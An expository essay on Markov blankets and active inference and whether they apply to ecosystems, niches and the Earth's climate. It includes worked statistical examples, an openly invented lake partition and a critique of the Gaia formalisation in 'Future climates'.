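# Markov blankets and active inference applied to ecosystems and the biosphere

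## What a Markov blanket is and what active inference claims

Active inference is a theory of living things, developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an organism guesses at the causes of what it senses and acts so that its senses match its expectations. It rests on a more general claim, the free-energy principle, which holds that an observer can describe any system in these terms as long as the system persists and a statistical boundary separates it from its surroundings. That boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables which, once known, makes the variables inside statistically independent of those outside. Friston began with the brain, and since 2013 he and others have extended the principle to cells, ecosystems, and the Earth's biosphere and climate. This raises the question of whether a forest or a planet can have a boundary in the sense in which, on this theory,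 a cell has one.

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the cell as their intuitive example. If a cell's blanket decays, nothing distinguishes the cell from everything else, and it ceases to exist. A forest has no membrane. Water, seeds, deer and carbon dioxide cross its edge all day, and two ecologists could draw that edge in different places. It could still have a Markov blanket, because a blanket is a boundary in state space, meaning a division among the variables that describe a system. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, stress that this boundary only sometimes coincides with a surface such as the wall of a cell. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, finds blankets at every scale, from a solar system to a planet, a city, a commuter's brain and a single cell, and treats each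 as composed of smaller things with blankets of their own. If he is right, there is no obvious reason to limit blankets to organisms and their parts.

### Pearl's definition

Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if learning one of them tells an observer nothing about the other once the third is known. In symbols:

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid x_3) = p(x_1 \mid x_3)\,p(x_2 \mid x_3)$$

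Knowing that it has rained in the hills helps an observer predict the level of a lake in the valley. But if the rain reaches the lake only through one river, and the observer has already measured the river, knowing about the rain doesn't improve the prediction.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes it conditionally independent of all the rest. It consists of the variable's parents (the points with arrows into it), its children (the points its arrows lead to), and its children's other parents. In a seven-variable example from Kirchhoff and colleagues, variable 5 has parents 2 and 3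 and children 6 and 7, and variable 4 is another parent of one of those children. The blanket of 5 is therefore 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which leaves only variable 1 outside it.

Variable 4 has to be in the blanket because knowing about a shared effect links its causes. For example, drought and beetles may strike a wood independently of each other, but both kill trees. An observer who finds a dead tree and then learns that there was no drought has reason to suspect beetles. A blanket that contains the effect must therefore contain its other causes too.

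Pearl used Markov blankets to reduce the work of inference. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues show a network with eighteen hidden variables, where a statistician can estimate one variable by averaging over the six in its blanket and ignoring the other eleven. They call a blanket used as a tool for inference a Pearl blanket, and one that a theorist takes to be a real boundary in the world a Friston blanket.

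### A blanket in numbers

Take one variable outside, one in the blanket and one inside. Scale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let them follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. Suppose that outside and blanket correlate at 0.8, and blanket and inside at 0.5. If the blanket carries the whole connection, outside and inside must correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The partial correlation measures whatever connection remains once the blanket is known:

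$$r_{OI\cdot B} = \frac{r_{OI} - r_{OB}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{OB}^2)(1 - r_{BI}^2)}}$$

Here O, B and I stand for outside, blanket and inside. If the outside–inside correlation is 0.4, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the blanket is perfect. If it is 0.5, the result is 0.1 / √(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.19, which means some of the connection bypasses the blanket.

Suppose the blanket variable is 1. With the perfect blanket, the best guess for the inside variable is 0.5, whatever the outside variable is. With the leaky one, the best guess is 0.33 if the outside variable is 0.2 and 0.67 if it is 1.4. Conditional mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another once a third is known. It is zero for the perfect blanket and about 0.03 bits for the leaky one. With the leaky blanket, the inside and outside variables share about 0.21 bits when the blanket variable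 is unknown, so the blanket still screens off most of that information.

Inside and outside correlate in both cases. A blanket accounts for the connection between them without isolating the inside from the world. The two cases are also hard to tell apart by eye. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.19 at the usual 5% level requires roughly 210 independent observations, which would take an ecologist two centuries at one reading a year.

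A partial correlation of zero establishes conditional independence if the variables are jointly normal, but otherwise a dependence can remain. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general test. Two variables are conditionally independent, given all the others, if the mixed second derivative of −ln *p* with respect to the two is zero everywhere, where *p* is the joint probability. For normal variables, this derivative is the matching entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the example, it is zero at 0.4 but not at 0.5.

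### Four kinds of state

Pearl's networks contain no loops, whereas a cell and its surroundings affect each other all the time. The free-energy literature therefore starts from equations for how variables change over time. Friston and colleagues assign every variable to one of four sets, an assignment known as a partition: external states η, sensory states *s*, active states *a* and internal states μ. The sensory and active states together make up the blanket. The simplest arrangement has these equations:

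$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}
$$

The dot stands for a rate of change. Each *f* is a flow, the direction in which the variables would move without noise, and each ω is random noise, independent of the other three noise terms.

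Internal states are absent from the first two lines, so they do not directly change the external or sensory states. External states are absent from the last two, so they do not directly change the active or internal states. This lack of direct influence is called sparse coupling. Influence travels inward through the sensory states and outward through the active states. In the example of a single cell, Friston and colleagues treat the chemistry inside the cell as internal, its surface as sensory, and the actin filaments beneath the surface (protein fibres that change the cell's shape) as active. The names come from biology, but the equations do not require sense organs or muscles. To apply them to a forest, someone has to decide which measurable quantities count as external, sensory, active or internal states.

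These equations describe influences, whereas Pearl's definition concerns probabilities. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) pointed out that Friston's publications had used "Markov blanket" sometimes for a structure of influences and sometimes for a relation between probabilities, and that nobody had established how the two relate. Whether sparse coupling guarantees a blanket in Pearl's sense is a disputed mathematical question.

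### Steady state and surprise

A Markov blanket is defined relative to a probability distribution, so if the distribution changes over time, the blanket may change too. This is why the theory uses the non-equilibrium steady state, a condition in which energy flows through a system while the probabilities of its states stay constant. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, explain it with a cup of coffee and cream. Left alone, the cream spreads evenly and the cup reaches equilibrium. If somebody keeps stirring in one direction, the concentrations also stay constant, but the liquid circulates only as long as the stirring supplies energy. Organisms resemble the stirred cup in that they must take in energy to stay as they are. Only the probabilities have to stay constant in a steady state, so the numbers of hares and lynxes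 can rise and fall indefinitely, provided that each combination of numbers occurs as often as before.

The surprise of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is the state's probability. A state with probability one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability one in a hundred a surprise of 4.61. Nobody need feel anything. At steady state the flow of the whole system splits into two parts:

$$f = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \mathfrak{I}, \qquad \mathfrak{I} = -\ln p$$

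Γ is the strength of the noise, and its term moves the system towards less surprising states while the noise scatters it again. *Q* is the circulation, and its term moves the system around among equally probable states, as the stirring does. (A correction term appears if *Q* or Γ varies from state to state.) Any system with a steady state and noise of this kind obeys the equation, including the coffee. Movement towards unsurprising states is therefore part of having a steady state and is not unique to living things.

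### Variational free energy

Surprise is hard to compute, because the probability of a sensory state depends on every possible cause of it. Statisticians get round the difficulty with a stand-in. Let *q*(η) be a guess, a probability distribution over the external states. The variational free energy is then

$$F = D\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s)\big] - \ln p(s) \;\ge\; -\ln p(s)$$

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess differs from the correct distribution of causes given the sensory state. It is never negative, and it is zero when the guess is right. Free energy can therefore never fall below surprise. This is the version for sensory states alone; Friston and colleagues apply the same bound to the sensory, active and internal states together. They also warn that this is not the free energy of thermodynamics, which deserves attention when the system in question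 is a planet with a real energy budget.

For example, a plant's soil might be dry on one day in five, and its leaves might go limp 90% of the time in dry soil and 10% of the time in moist soil. Limp leaves then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. Given limp leaves, the correct probability that the soil is dry is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. If the plant's internal state corresponds to a probability of 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.08 and the free energy is 1.43. A better guess can lower the free energy to 1.35 at best. To lower it further, the leaves have to change. Firm leaves have a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30, and the plant may get them back by closing its pores.

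In the theory, the improved guess is perception and closing the pores is action. Kirchhoff and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that changes in internal states can reduce only the divergence and changes in active states can reduce only the surprise. Active inference combines perception and action. Models that plan ahead choose among courses of action using a different quantity, the expected free energy, which scores observations that have not yet arrived. Ramstead and colleagues note that expected free energy is not a bound on surprise, so a result about one kind of free energy does not carry over to the other without further argument.

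### From a blanket to inference

The claim that a plant, or anything else with a blanket, behaves as if it held such a guess requires an argument, and each step adds an assumption.

1. The variables follow equations of the kind given above, a smooth flow plus noise without memory. Millidge and colleagues note that a system whose past matters needs extra variables to carry its history. A forest with a bank of old seeds in its soil would be such a system.

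2. A steady state exists, and the system reaches it. Millidge and colleagues present this as an axiom. The theory describes how a system behaves at its steady state and leaves open how it got there.

3. The steady-state distribution has a blanket: given the sensory and active states, the internal and external states are independent.

4. The circulating part of the flow does not link the two sides in the wrong places. With that restriction, the active and internal states move down the surprise of the system's own states (internal, sensory and active), and external states drop out of the expression.

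5. A synchronisation map exists. This is a function from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state, given the blanket. In the three-variable example, a blanket reading of *b* makes 0.5*b* the most likely inside value and 0.8*b* the most likely outside value, so the map multiplies by 1.6. If the blanket and the inside did not correlate at all, the most likely inside value would always be 0, while the outside value still varied, and no map could recover it. Ramstead and colleagues accordingly require that different blanket states go with different most likely internal states. Friston and colleagues add a condition on size: the active states must outnumber the sensory ones, and so must the internal states. A model with one sensory variable would need at least two of each.

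6. The most likely internal state counts as the parameters of *q*, the guess about external states. Friston and colleagues bring this in by stipulation. They define *q* as the correct distribution of external states given the sensory ones, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise. Movement down the one is then movement down the other. In the earlier version of the argument that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined, the existence of a suitable *q* was likewise a separate assertion.

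It is a factual question whether a forest keeps to a steady state and whether some set of measurable quantities screens its inside from its outside, but whether its internal states are beliefs is mostly a matter of definition. Ramstead and colleagues say that such systems "look as if" they estimate the causes of their sensory states, and they use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution. Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics. As mathematics it is not falsifiable, and it makes a testable claim only when someone commits to a specific model of a specific system.

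Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that the conclusion therefore applies even to coupled pendulums. They distinguish the "mere" active inference of pendulums from "adaptive" active inference, in which an organism can change how it is coupled to its surroundings. The formalism is also symmetrical. Millidge and colleagues observe that the environment models the system just as the system models the environment, so anyone who concludes that a forest infers its climate must accept that the climate infers the forest. A proof that the biosphere has a Markov blanket would not, on its own, show whether the biosphere is more like a cell or a pair of pendulums.

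The steady-state assumption seems hard to satisfy for a planet that has been through ice ages. A second formulation doesn't need the assumptions about steady states and circulation. It works with paths, the histories of the variables over time. Friston and colleagues show that the internal and external histories are independent given the starting states and the history of the blanket, and that this follows directly from which variables are missing from the four equations. However, Ramstead and colleagues say that this formulation leaves the specific form of the flow of internal and active states undetermined.

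### The Gaia hypothesis

The idea that the Earth regulates itself is older than the free-energy principle. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis wrote in 1974 of "atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere". Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, define Gaia as all life together with the non-living processes it interacts with, and the Gaia hypothesis as the claim that this whole's behaviour, such as regulating temperature, is generally good for life. Evolutionary biologists, including Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle, objected to the talk of purpose. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a model planet under a slowly brightening sun, with dark daisies that absorb heat and pale ones that reflect it. Dark daisies spread while the planet is cold, which warms it, and pale ones take over as it heats up, which cools it. The temperature stays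 within the range that daisies tolerate for much longer than it would on a bare planet, though no daisy aims at this. Watson and Lovelock offered the model as a parable to show that regulation can arise from the coupling of life and environment. Doolittle, who has since become far more sympathetic to Gaia, still objects that the regulation in Daisyworld is "baked in".

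## The argument that ecosystems have Markov blankets

Proponents of the free-energy principle argue from smaller systems to larger ones. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, organs form organisms, and organisms live in groups and ecosystems, with the Earth as a whole at the top. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that every one of these systems has its own Markov blanket. As with the cell, they argue that if an observer can distinguish a system from everything else, it must have a blanket. In *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues make the claim for any system that exists and keeps returning to the same states, up to and including the "eco-niche", the surroundings that organisms live in and alter.

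Being able to distinguish an ecosystem from its surroundings doesn't show that it has a Markov blanket. Anyone can distinguish two counties by a line on a map, although air, roads and rivers cross the line everywhere. Hesp and colleagues cite a theorem, but it assumes that the system already has a Markov blanket and concludes that the system maintains its own structure, so it can't show that a forest has a blanket.

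Any group of variables in one of Pearl's Bayesian networks has a Markov blanket, even a group chosen arbitrarily. The claim that ecosystems have blankets is therefore interesting only if a fairly small set of variables separates the ecosystem from much of the rest of the world, and continues to do so as the ecosystem changes.

Kirchhoff and colleagues set a stricter condition. Small things with blankets make up a larger thing with its own blanket only when the behaviour of the whole affects the parts. A closed forest canopy might qualify, because the trees make the shade and the shade determines which seedlings grow. But they concede that they have not shown that nested blankets arise by themselves under the right conditions. They refer instead to simulations that Palacios, Razi and colleagues later published in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020).

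### From one scale to the next

In *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019) describe the formal procedure for Friston's nesting of things within things and propose extending the free-energy principle to organisms and their surroundings together.

The procedure requires only a record of which variables directly influence which others. The analyst picks a cluster of densely coupled variables as internal states, identifies their Markov blanket, and treats the two together as one particle. The analyst repeats this with the remaining variables until every variable belongs to a particle. In the illustration, each particle has three internal and six blanket variables. Slowly changing mixtures of each particle's blanket variables become the variables at the next scale up, where the analyst repeats the procedure. The internal variables drop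 out because nothing outside the particle responds to them directly.

A small example shows why the slow mixtures are the ones to keep. Suppose two neighbouring patches of a lake exchange water, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the amounts by which the algae in each exceed their average, with time in days:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + 0.9\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 0.9\,x_1 - x_2$$

Adding the equations shows that the sum of the two quantities decays at a rate of 0.1 a day, so it fades over about ten days. Subtracting them shows that the difference decays at 1.9 a day, so it fades in about half a day. The sum is therefore enough to describe how the lake changes from week to week.

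Summing the patches can break the blanket, though. Suppose *x*₁ is the perfect blanket in the earlier three-variable example, and the outside and inside variables relate to *x*₂ only through *x*₁. If independent disturbances of equal strength act on the two patches, *x*₁ and *x*₂ correlate at 0.9, and replacing *x*₁ with the sum raises the partial correlation between outside and inside from 0 to 0.04, a negligible leak. If the patches exchange no water, it rises to 0.26, a worse leak than the 0.19 in the earlier example. A blanket at one scale therefore doesn't guarantee a blanket at the next. Whether there is one depends on how fast the parts mix, which has to be measured.

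The recipe always produces particles because it stops only when every variable belongs to one. In the worked examples, the analyst also chooses how many internal states to look for. None of the resulting particles has to match what an ecologist would call a lake or a forest. Ramstead and colleagues suggest applying the recipe to equations from evolutionary biology or to links in social media networks, but they do not specify which parts of an actual ecosystem influence which others.

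Ramstead and colleagues justify blankets in general by arguing that forces act over short distances. If parts of a system affect only their neighbours, remote parts must be conditionally independent given what lies between them. This is reasonable for molecules, but much less so for a river where salmon bring nitrogen from the ocean. They say that how the boundary is implemented becomes less clear with each step up in scale. They also concede that the nested-blanket theory in *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) did not explain how large ensembles come to form blankets. That paper treated its hierarchy of scales as purely descriptive, with every level describing the same system.

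Bruineberg and Hesp, and separately Kirmayer, had objected that large-scale phenomena may be too transient for the formalism. A lake, for example, can turn from clear to green in a few summers. Ramstead and colleagues answer that groups inherit stability from their niches, because the physical traces of behaviour coordinate organisms over long times and distances. This is a fair reply on transience, since a beaver dam can outlast the beavers that built it. But it doesn't establish the conditional independence that a Markov blanket requires, because water, fish and beavers can go round a dam even if it stands for a century.

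### What a pendulum does and what an organism does

Kirchhoff and colleagues explain what separates an organism from a pendulum by starting with Christiaan Huygens's clocks, whose pendulums hang from a shared beam and fall into step. The beam is the Markov blanket, because once an observer knows how it moves, the swing of one pendulum gives no further information about the other. If somebody holds the beam still, the pendulums stop synchronising. Kirchhoff and colleagues count a pendulum's position as its active state and its velocity as its sensory state. Each pendulum's motion carries information about the other's, so each can be said to infer the other, which is all that mere active inference requires.

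Adaptive active inference requires a model that extends into the future. An animal that can't swim avoids a riverbank without first experiencing drowning, which the theory explains as choosing the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. A pendulum, by contrast, can only respond to the beam it hangs from. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump between beams, which they suggest would seek out beams whose vibrations revealed other pendulums.

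They include ecosystems among their nested systems but do not say which kind of inference an ecosystem performs. Adaptive inference looks hard to find there. An oak that sheds its leaves as the days shorten, before any frost, arguably acts on a forecast. A wood of oaks also loses its leaves, but only because each tree sheds its own, and nothing at the level of the wood compares keeping the leaves with dropping them. Daisyworld likewise keeps its temperature in range without comparing courses of action, so it would count as performing mere active inference at best.

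Their one detailed case of a blanket that reaches into the environment is the water boatman, an insect that breathes under water from air bubbles trapped by tiny hairs on its abdomen. They conclude that the bubbles belong to its blanket because the insect could not minimise its free energy without them. But it could not do so without the sun either, and nobody puts the sun in its blanket. An organism can need something to survive without that thing being part of what screens it off statistically. The bubbles may well be both, but if an ecosystem's blanket included whatever the ecosystem needs to survive, it would include almost everything.

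### Organisms and niches that infer each other

Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify the surroundings that they and others live in, as when beavers build dams or earthworms turn over soil. Biologists dispute whether it is an evolutionary process alongside natural selection. Dawkins thought most such effects were too loosely tied to the organism's genes to count. A dam may help the genes of the beavers that build it, but he regarded its effects on other species as by-products. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018) reply in *A variational approach to niche construction* that both adaptations and by-products can improve the fit between organism and niche, and that free energy measures this fit.

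The argument's main step is to swap internal with external states, and sensory with active ones, which leaves the pattern of missing influences unchanged. An organism's active states are then the sensory states of its niche, the two share one blanket, and each infers the other. This follows provided that the niche also meets the other assumptions, including the steady state. However, the swap creates a problem that is not discussed, because the later requirement that active states outnumber sensory ones cannot hold for both the organism and its niche when the active states of one are the sensory states of the other.

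Constant and colleagues then offer a lemma that if internal and external states synchronise, the free energies of organism and niche reach their minimum together. They call the proof heuristic, and it covers only identical synchronisation, in which the states on the two sides match exactly. They describe extending it to unlike systems as a further heuristic step, which would be needed for an otter and its river.

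They illustrate the lemma with a simulation of two songbirds, which Friston and Chris Frith had built as a model of communication. Both birds have the same generative model, or built-in expectations about how songs unfold, but they start from different guesses. Each sings for two seconds and then listens. Their songs diverge chaotically when the birds can't hear each other, but when they can, their internal states come to match. In a second run, the bird with less precise expectations learns from the bird with more precise ones.

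In this application, one of the two simulated birds stands in for the niche. The simulation shows that two systems with the same elaborate model can synchronize, but a riverbank has no such model, and it still has to be shown that one could take the second bird's place. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, come closer to the subject by simulating an agent that alters its niche, and find that altering the niche can improve the fit between the two. *Extended active inference* treats changes in the environment as a form of learning, by analogy with how experience changes a brain. The equations permit this, but it remains an analogy until somebody shows that a patch of ground meets the conditions for applying them.

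The closest Constant and colleagues come to field evidence is the example of capuchin monkeys in Boa Vista, Brazil. Adults crack palm nuts with stones and leave behind hammers, bits of shell and oily residue on the anvils. These traces last for years and attract young monkeys, who practise there. On the variational account, the site has taken up a regularity in the monkeys' behaviour and passes it on. But the observations come from primatology, and one could explain them without a Markov blanket. Constant and colleagues say that empirical work is still to come and that their approach has so far considered only positive feedbacks. That is a large gap if the aim is to explain regulation, because Daisyworld and a thermostat both work by negative feedback.

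The symmetry also makes it harder to say what type of object a blanket encloses. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) found that, in a simulation of a burning fuse, the state of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the internal states did. It concludes that a type of object defined by its blanket is always specific to an environment. By that standard, a pond among farms and a similar pond on a moor could be different types of object.

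### The parts that variational ecology assigns

Variational ecology gives each of the four sets a role at the scale of a niche. Its key term is "affordance", meaning an action that the surroundings make possible for a creature with the right abilities, as a low branch lets a bird perch. Ramstead and colleagues use the example of a desire path, the dirt track that appears where people keep cutting across a park.

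The internal states of the niche are the physical features of the environment that organisms have shaped through repeated activity, here the ground worn by walkers cutting a corner. Ramstead and colleagues exclude changes caused by volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. The external states are the organisms' regular habits, here the walkers' preference for the shorter route. The blanket is the field of affordances, through which the niche "senses" walkers when they tread on it and "acts" on them by offering a way across. The worn ground also serves as the model, because its layout corresponds to the walkers' habit of cutting the corner. Grass takes on this layout more readily than concrete does.

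These assignments all rest on an analogy, mostly with a cell and its membrane. Ramstead and colleagues are fairly open about this, describing affordances as "interesting candidates" for the blanket that one could "in principle" use to define the partition. They report no test of whether the state of a path is independent of walkers' habits once the affordances are known, and it is not obvious what one would measure to record an affordance.

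A more basic difficulty is that this partition puts the organisms outside the niche, whereas ecologists use "ecosystem" to mean organisms and their surroundings together. Ramstead and colleagues also sketch a larger system in which animals, paths and tools are all internal states, behind a blanket that separates one niche from another. An ecosystem would need this kind of blanket, but they do not say what it consists of. They infer that it must exist, "in virtue of" the free-energy principle, if the niche and its parts keep returning to the same states, but the principle applies only to systems that have blankets.

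Kirchhoff and colleagues, Constant and colleagues, and Ramstead and colleagues do not name a set of measurable variables for any particular ecosystem. Their examples are an insect, a troop of monkeys, a path and an office. In the office example, the receptionist is a sensory state and the press officer is an active state.

### A lake divided three ways

An example with an invented lake and invented numbers shows what naming the variables would involve. One stream runs into the lake from farmland and another runs out. Gulls nest on the shore and feed at a landfill beyond the ridge that encloses the catchment, the land that drains into the lake.

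| Where the line runs | Internal | Sensory | Active | External | A flow that bypasses the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline | Water level, phosphorus in the water, algae, fish | Inlet flow and its phosphorus, sunlight | Outlet flow, midges leaving the water | Farm soil, gulls, landfill | Groundwater seeping through the lake bed |
| Edge of the catchment | The lake, the inlet, farm soil | Rain, sunlight, fertiliser deliveries | Outlet flow, crops hauled away | Weather elsewhere, landfill, river downstream | Dust blowing over the ridge with phosphorus in it |
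| Community of species | Algae, fish, gulls | Inlet phosphorus, sunlight, refuse tipped at the landfill | Phosphorus in the water, food left at the landfill | Farm soil, households, other birds | A virus that gulls catch from other birds at a winter roost |

The same quantity can have different roles in different rows. Phosphorus in the water is an internal state for the shoreline but an active state for the community, because algae take it up directly and the farms affect it only through the inlet. A small change in behaviour can also break a partition. The catchment's partition fails if a farmer tests the soil before ordering fertiliser, because an internal state then directly changes a sensory one.

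How much a bypass matters depends on how much it varies rather than on how much it carries. Suppose groundwater brings the lake 40 kg of phosphorus every year without fail. The shoreline blanket omits it, but a constant tells an observer nothing about the outside, so no harm follows. Gull droppings are different. Suppose they bring 60 kg in an average year, rising and falling with the refuse tipped at the landfill, with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The stream's load has a standard deviation of 60 kg and release from the lake's own sediment one of 40 kg, and all three vary independently. The correlation between refuse and the phosphorus entering the water each year is then

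$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{60^2 + 20^2 + 40^2}} \approx 0.27$$

Once the observer knows the stream's load, the 60² term drops out and the correlation rises to 0.45. Measuring the blanket makes this leak easier to see because it removes most of the other variation. Even so, an ecologist taking one reading a year would need nearly forty years for an 80% chance of detecting the leak.

The ecologist could repair the blanket by adding droppings, dust and anything else that turns up to the sensory states. Each addition makes the statistical claim more likely to hold but also makes the boundary less like an edge. All three partitions could be repaired this way. Whether the existence of three partitions counts against blankets as real boundaries is a separate dispute.

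The three do not all nest, however. The lake lies inside the catchment, and their blankets nest as Kirchhoff and colleagues would expect, even sharing the outlet. The community fits inside neither the lake nor the catchment, because its gulls feed beyond the ridge. An ecologist could restore the hierarchy by counting the gulls as external, but would then be drawing the boundary to suit the theory.

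## Assigning climate variables to a Markov blanket

Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Future climates*, named variables for the whole Earth. Sergio Rubin was then at a climate research centre in Louvain, Belgium, and Friston is one of his co-authors. They set out to formalise the Gaia hypothesis in terms of free energy, and they filled the four roles as follows:

- **Internal states:** the metabolic rates of the biosphere, meaning how fast living things take in and transform energy and matter.
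- **External states:** solar radiation at the Earth's surface.
- **Active states:** changes in the greenhouse effect and in albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects.
- **Sensory states:** changes in global temperature, driven by the ocean.

The definitions of the roles explain these choices. Sunlight is an external state because organisms cannot brighten the Sun. Temperature is a sensory state because sunlight warms the ocean, and warmth changes how fast organisms grow and decay. The greenhouse effect and albedo are active states because organisms alter the air and the brightness of the planet. Plants take up carbon dioxide, some microbes release methane, and some marine algae give off a sulphur gas that helps clouds form. The external state is specifically radiation at the surface, which life can influence without influencing the Sun, because clouds reflect sunlight before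 it gets there.

Influence then runs in a loop. If more sunlight reaches the surface, the ocean slowly warms. Organisms then become more active and remove more carbon dioxide or brighten the clouds, which lowers the temperature. Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, describe sunlight and life in this scheme as influencing each other through the ocean's very slow reaction to changes in heat. But the loop can also amplify a change, because warmer soils release more carbon dioxide. The four roles are the same in either case, so the assignment alone doesn't show that life steadies the climate.

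### The influences that have to be missing

Let *R* stand for solar radiation at the surface, *T* for temperature, *G* for the greenhouse effect and albedo together, and *M* for metabolic rates. The four general equations from the first section then become:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{R} &= f_R(R, T, G) + \omega_R \\
\dot{T} &= f_T(R, T, G) + \omega_T \\
\dot{G} &= f_G(T, G, M) + \omega_G \\
\dot{M} &= f_M(T, G, M) + \omega_M
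\end{aligned}
$$

Each *f* could be almost any function, so the assignment constrains the model only by leaving certain variables out of each function. Each omission is a claim about the Earth, and ordinary processes contradict three of the four.

| Direct influence that has to be absent | A process that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on metabolic rates | Photosynthesis speeds up and slows down with the light |
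| Sunlight on the greenhouse effect and albedo | Strong sunlight can melt snow even in freezing air, which darkens the ground |
| Metabolic rates on temperature | Water evaporating from leaves cools the surface |
| Metabolic rates on surface sunlight | None of any size, because life changes surface sunlight mostly through clouds and haze, which count as albedo |

Photosynthesis is the hardest of these cases to fit. Sunlight powers nearly all life directly, and a cloud passing over a wheat field slows the crop's photosynthesis within minutes, long before the ocean's temperature could respond. A partition that puts sunlight outside the blanket and metabolism inside allows sunlight to affect metabolism only through ocean temperature.

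The leak might still be small from one year to the next. Once an observer knows how much sunlight clouds, ice and haze reflect, the yearly global total can change mainly through the Sun's output, which varies by only about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle. Such a small change would barely affect global photosynthesis. But this also leaves the biosphere with very little to infer, because the albedo already determines most of the answer. The Sun has changed far more over billions of years, so the direct link could matter more on that timescale.

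Whether the blanket holds is an empirical question. If it does, adding metabolic rates to an estimate of surface sunlight that already uses temperature, greenhouse effect and albedo should not improve the estimate. The abstract of *Future climates* presents the work as a formalisation and gives no measured value. *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* (Rubin, Heins and colleagues, 2026) also describes the earlier work as a formalisation of the Gaia hypothesis. It puts that formalisation into specific climate equations for a simulation with a somewhat different partition.

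Real data would not settle the matter quickly. The continuous record of atmospheric carbon dioxide began in 1958. Suppose researchers had yearly global values of all five quantities from 1959 to 2025, and each year were independent of the one before. These assumptions are generous, because global estimates of metabolic rates start only with satellites, and the ocean carries heat over from year to year. Even so, the partial correlation between sunlight and metabolism would have to be about 0.34 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. They would detect a partial correlation of 0.19, as in the earlier three-variable example, about one time in three.

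The ocean's slow response creates another difficulty. Two Earths could have the same temperature and the same air this year even though one has had bright decades and the other dim ones. Their soils and forests would still differ because of those decades, and if sunlight changes slowly, today's sunlight would differ too. This year's blanket states would then fail to separate metabolism from sunlight, although the full history of temperature and air might succeed. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis from the same line of research, argues that a boundary is properly defined as a blanket over such histories, and that this often entails a blanket over states at a single moment. A test on the climate would need to check whether it does there.

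The climate's many feedbacks are also a general reason for doubt. In a commentary he co-wrote, Buckley argues that living systems and their environments affect each other through so many feedbacks that Markov blankets should be highly unusual.

### How a steady climate becomes inference

A useful comparison is a house whose thermostat keeps it at 20 °C all winter. The indoor thermometer gives almost no information about the weather, but the boiler burns more gas on cold days, so somebody who knew the house well could work out the outdoor temperature from the gas meter. In active inference terms, the boiler "infers" the weather.

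The same reasoning works for a planet. A simple energy balance from climate physics sets the sunlight that the Earth absorbs equal to the heat that escapes to space:

$$\frac{S}{4}(1 - A) = \varepsilon\,\sigma T^4$$

Here *S* is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, *A* is the albedo, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε is the fraction of the surface's heat radiation that escapes through the greenhouse gases. Today *S*/4 is about 340 watts per square metre, the albedo is 0.3 and the surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. At that temperature the surface radiates about 390 watts per square metre, so ε must be 0.611.

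If the Sun were 25% weaker, roughly as it was when the Earth was young, the same albedo and greenhouse effect would give an average temperature of about −5 °C, and spreading ice would reflect more light and lower it further. Keeping the surface at 15 °C would take enough greenhouse gas to bring ε down to 0.458. The temperature would then be the same under both Suns, so an observer could not tell from it alone which one was shining. An observer who also knew ε and the albedo could calculate the sunlight exactly, as with the gas meter.

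If life holds ε at the right value, metabolic rates will differ between the two cases and correspond to different amounts of sunlight. That correspondence is the synchronisation map. The rest of the account mostly describes this map as inference. According to the *Future climates* abstract, treating the interaction between metabolism and sunlight as a Markov blanket "amounts to" describing the internal states as actively inferring the external ones. In this description, the metabolic rate is the parameter of a guess about sunlight, and changes in gases and clouds are actions that keep the temperature unsurprising.

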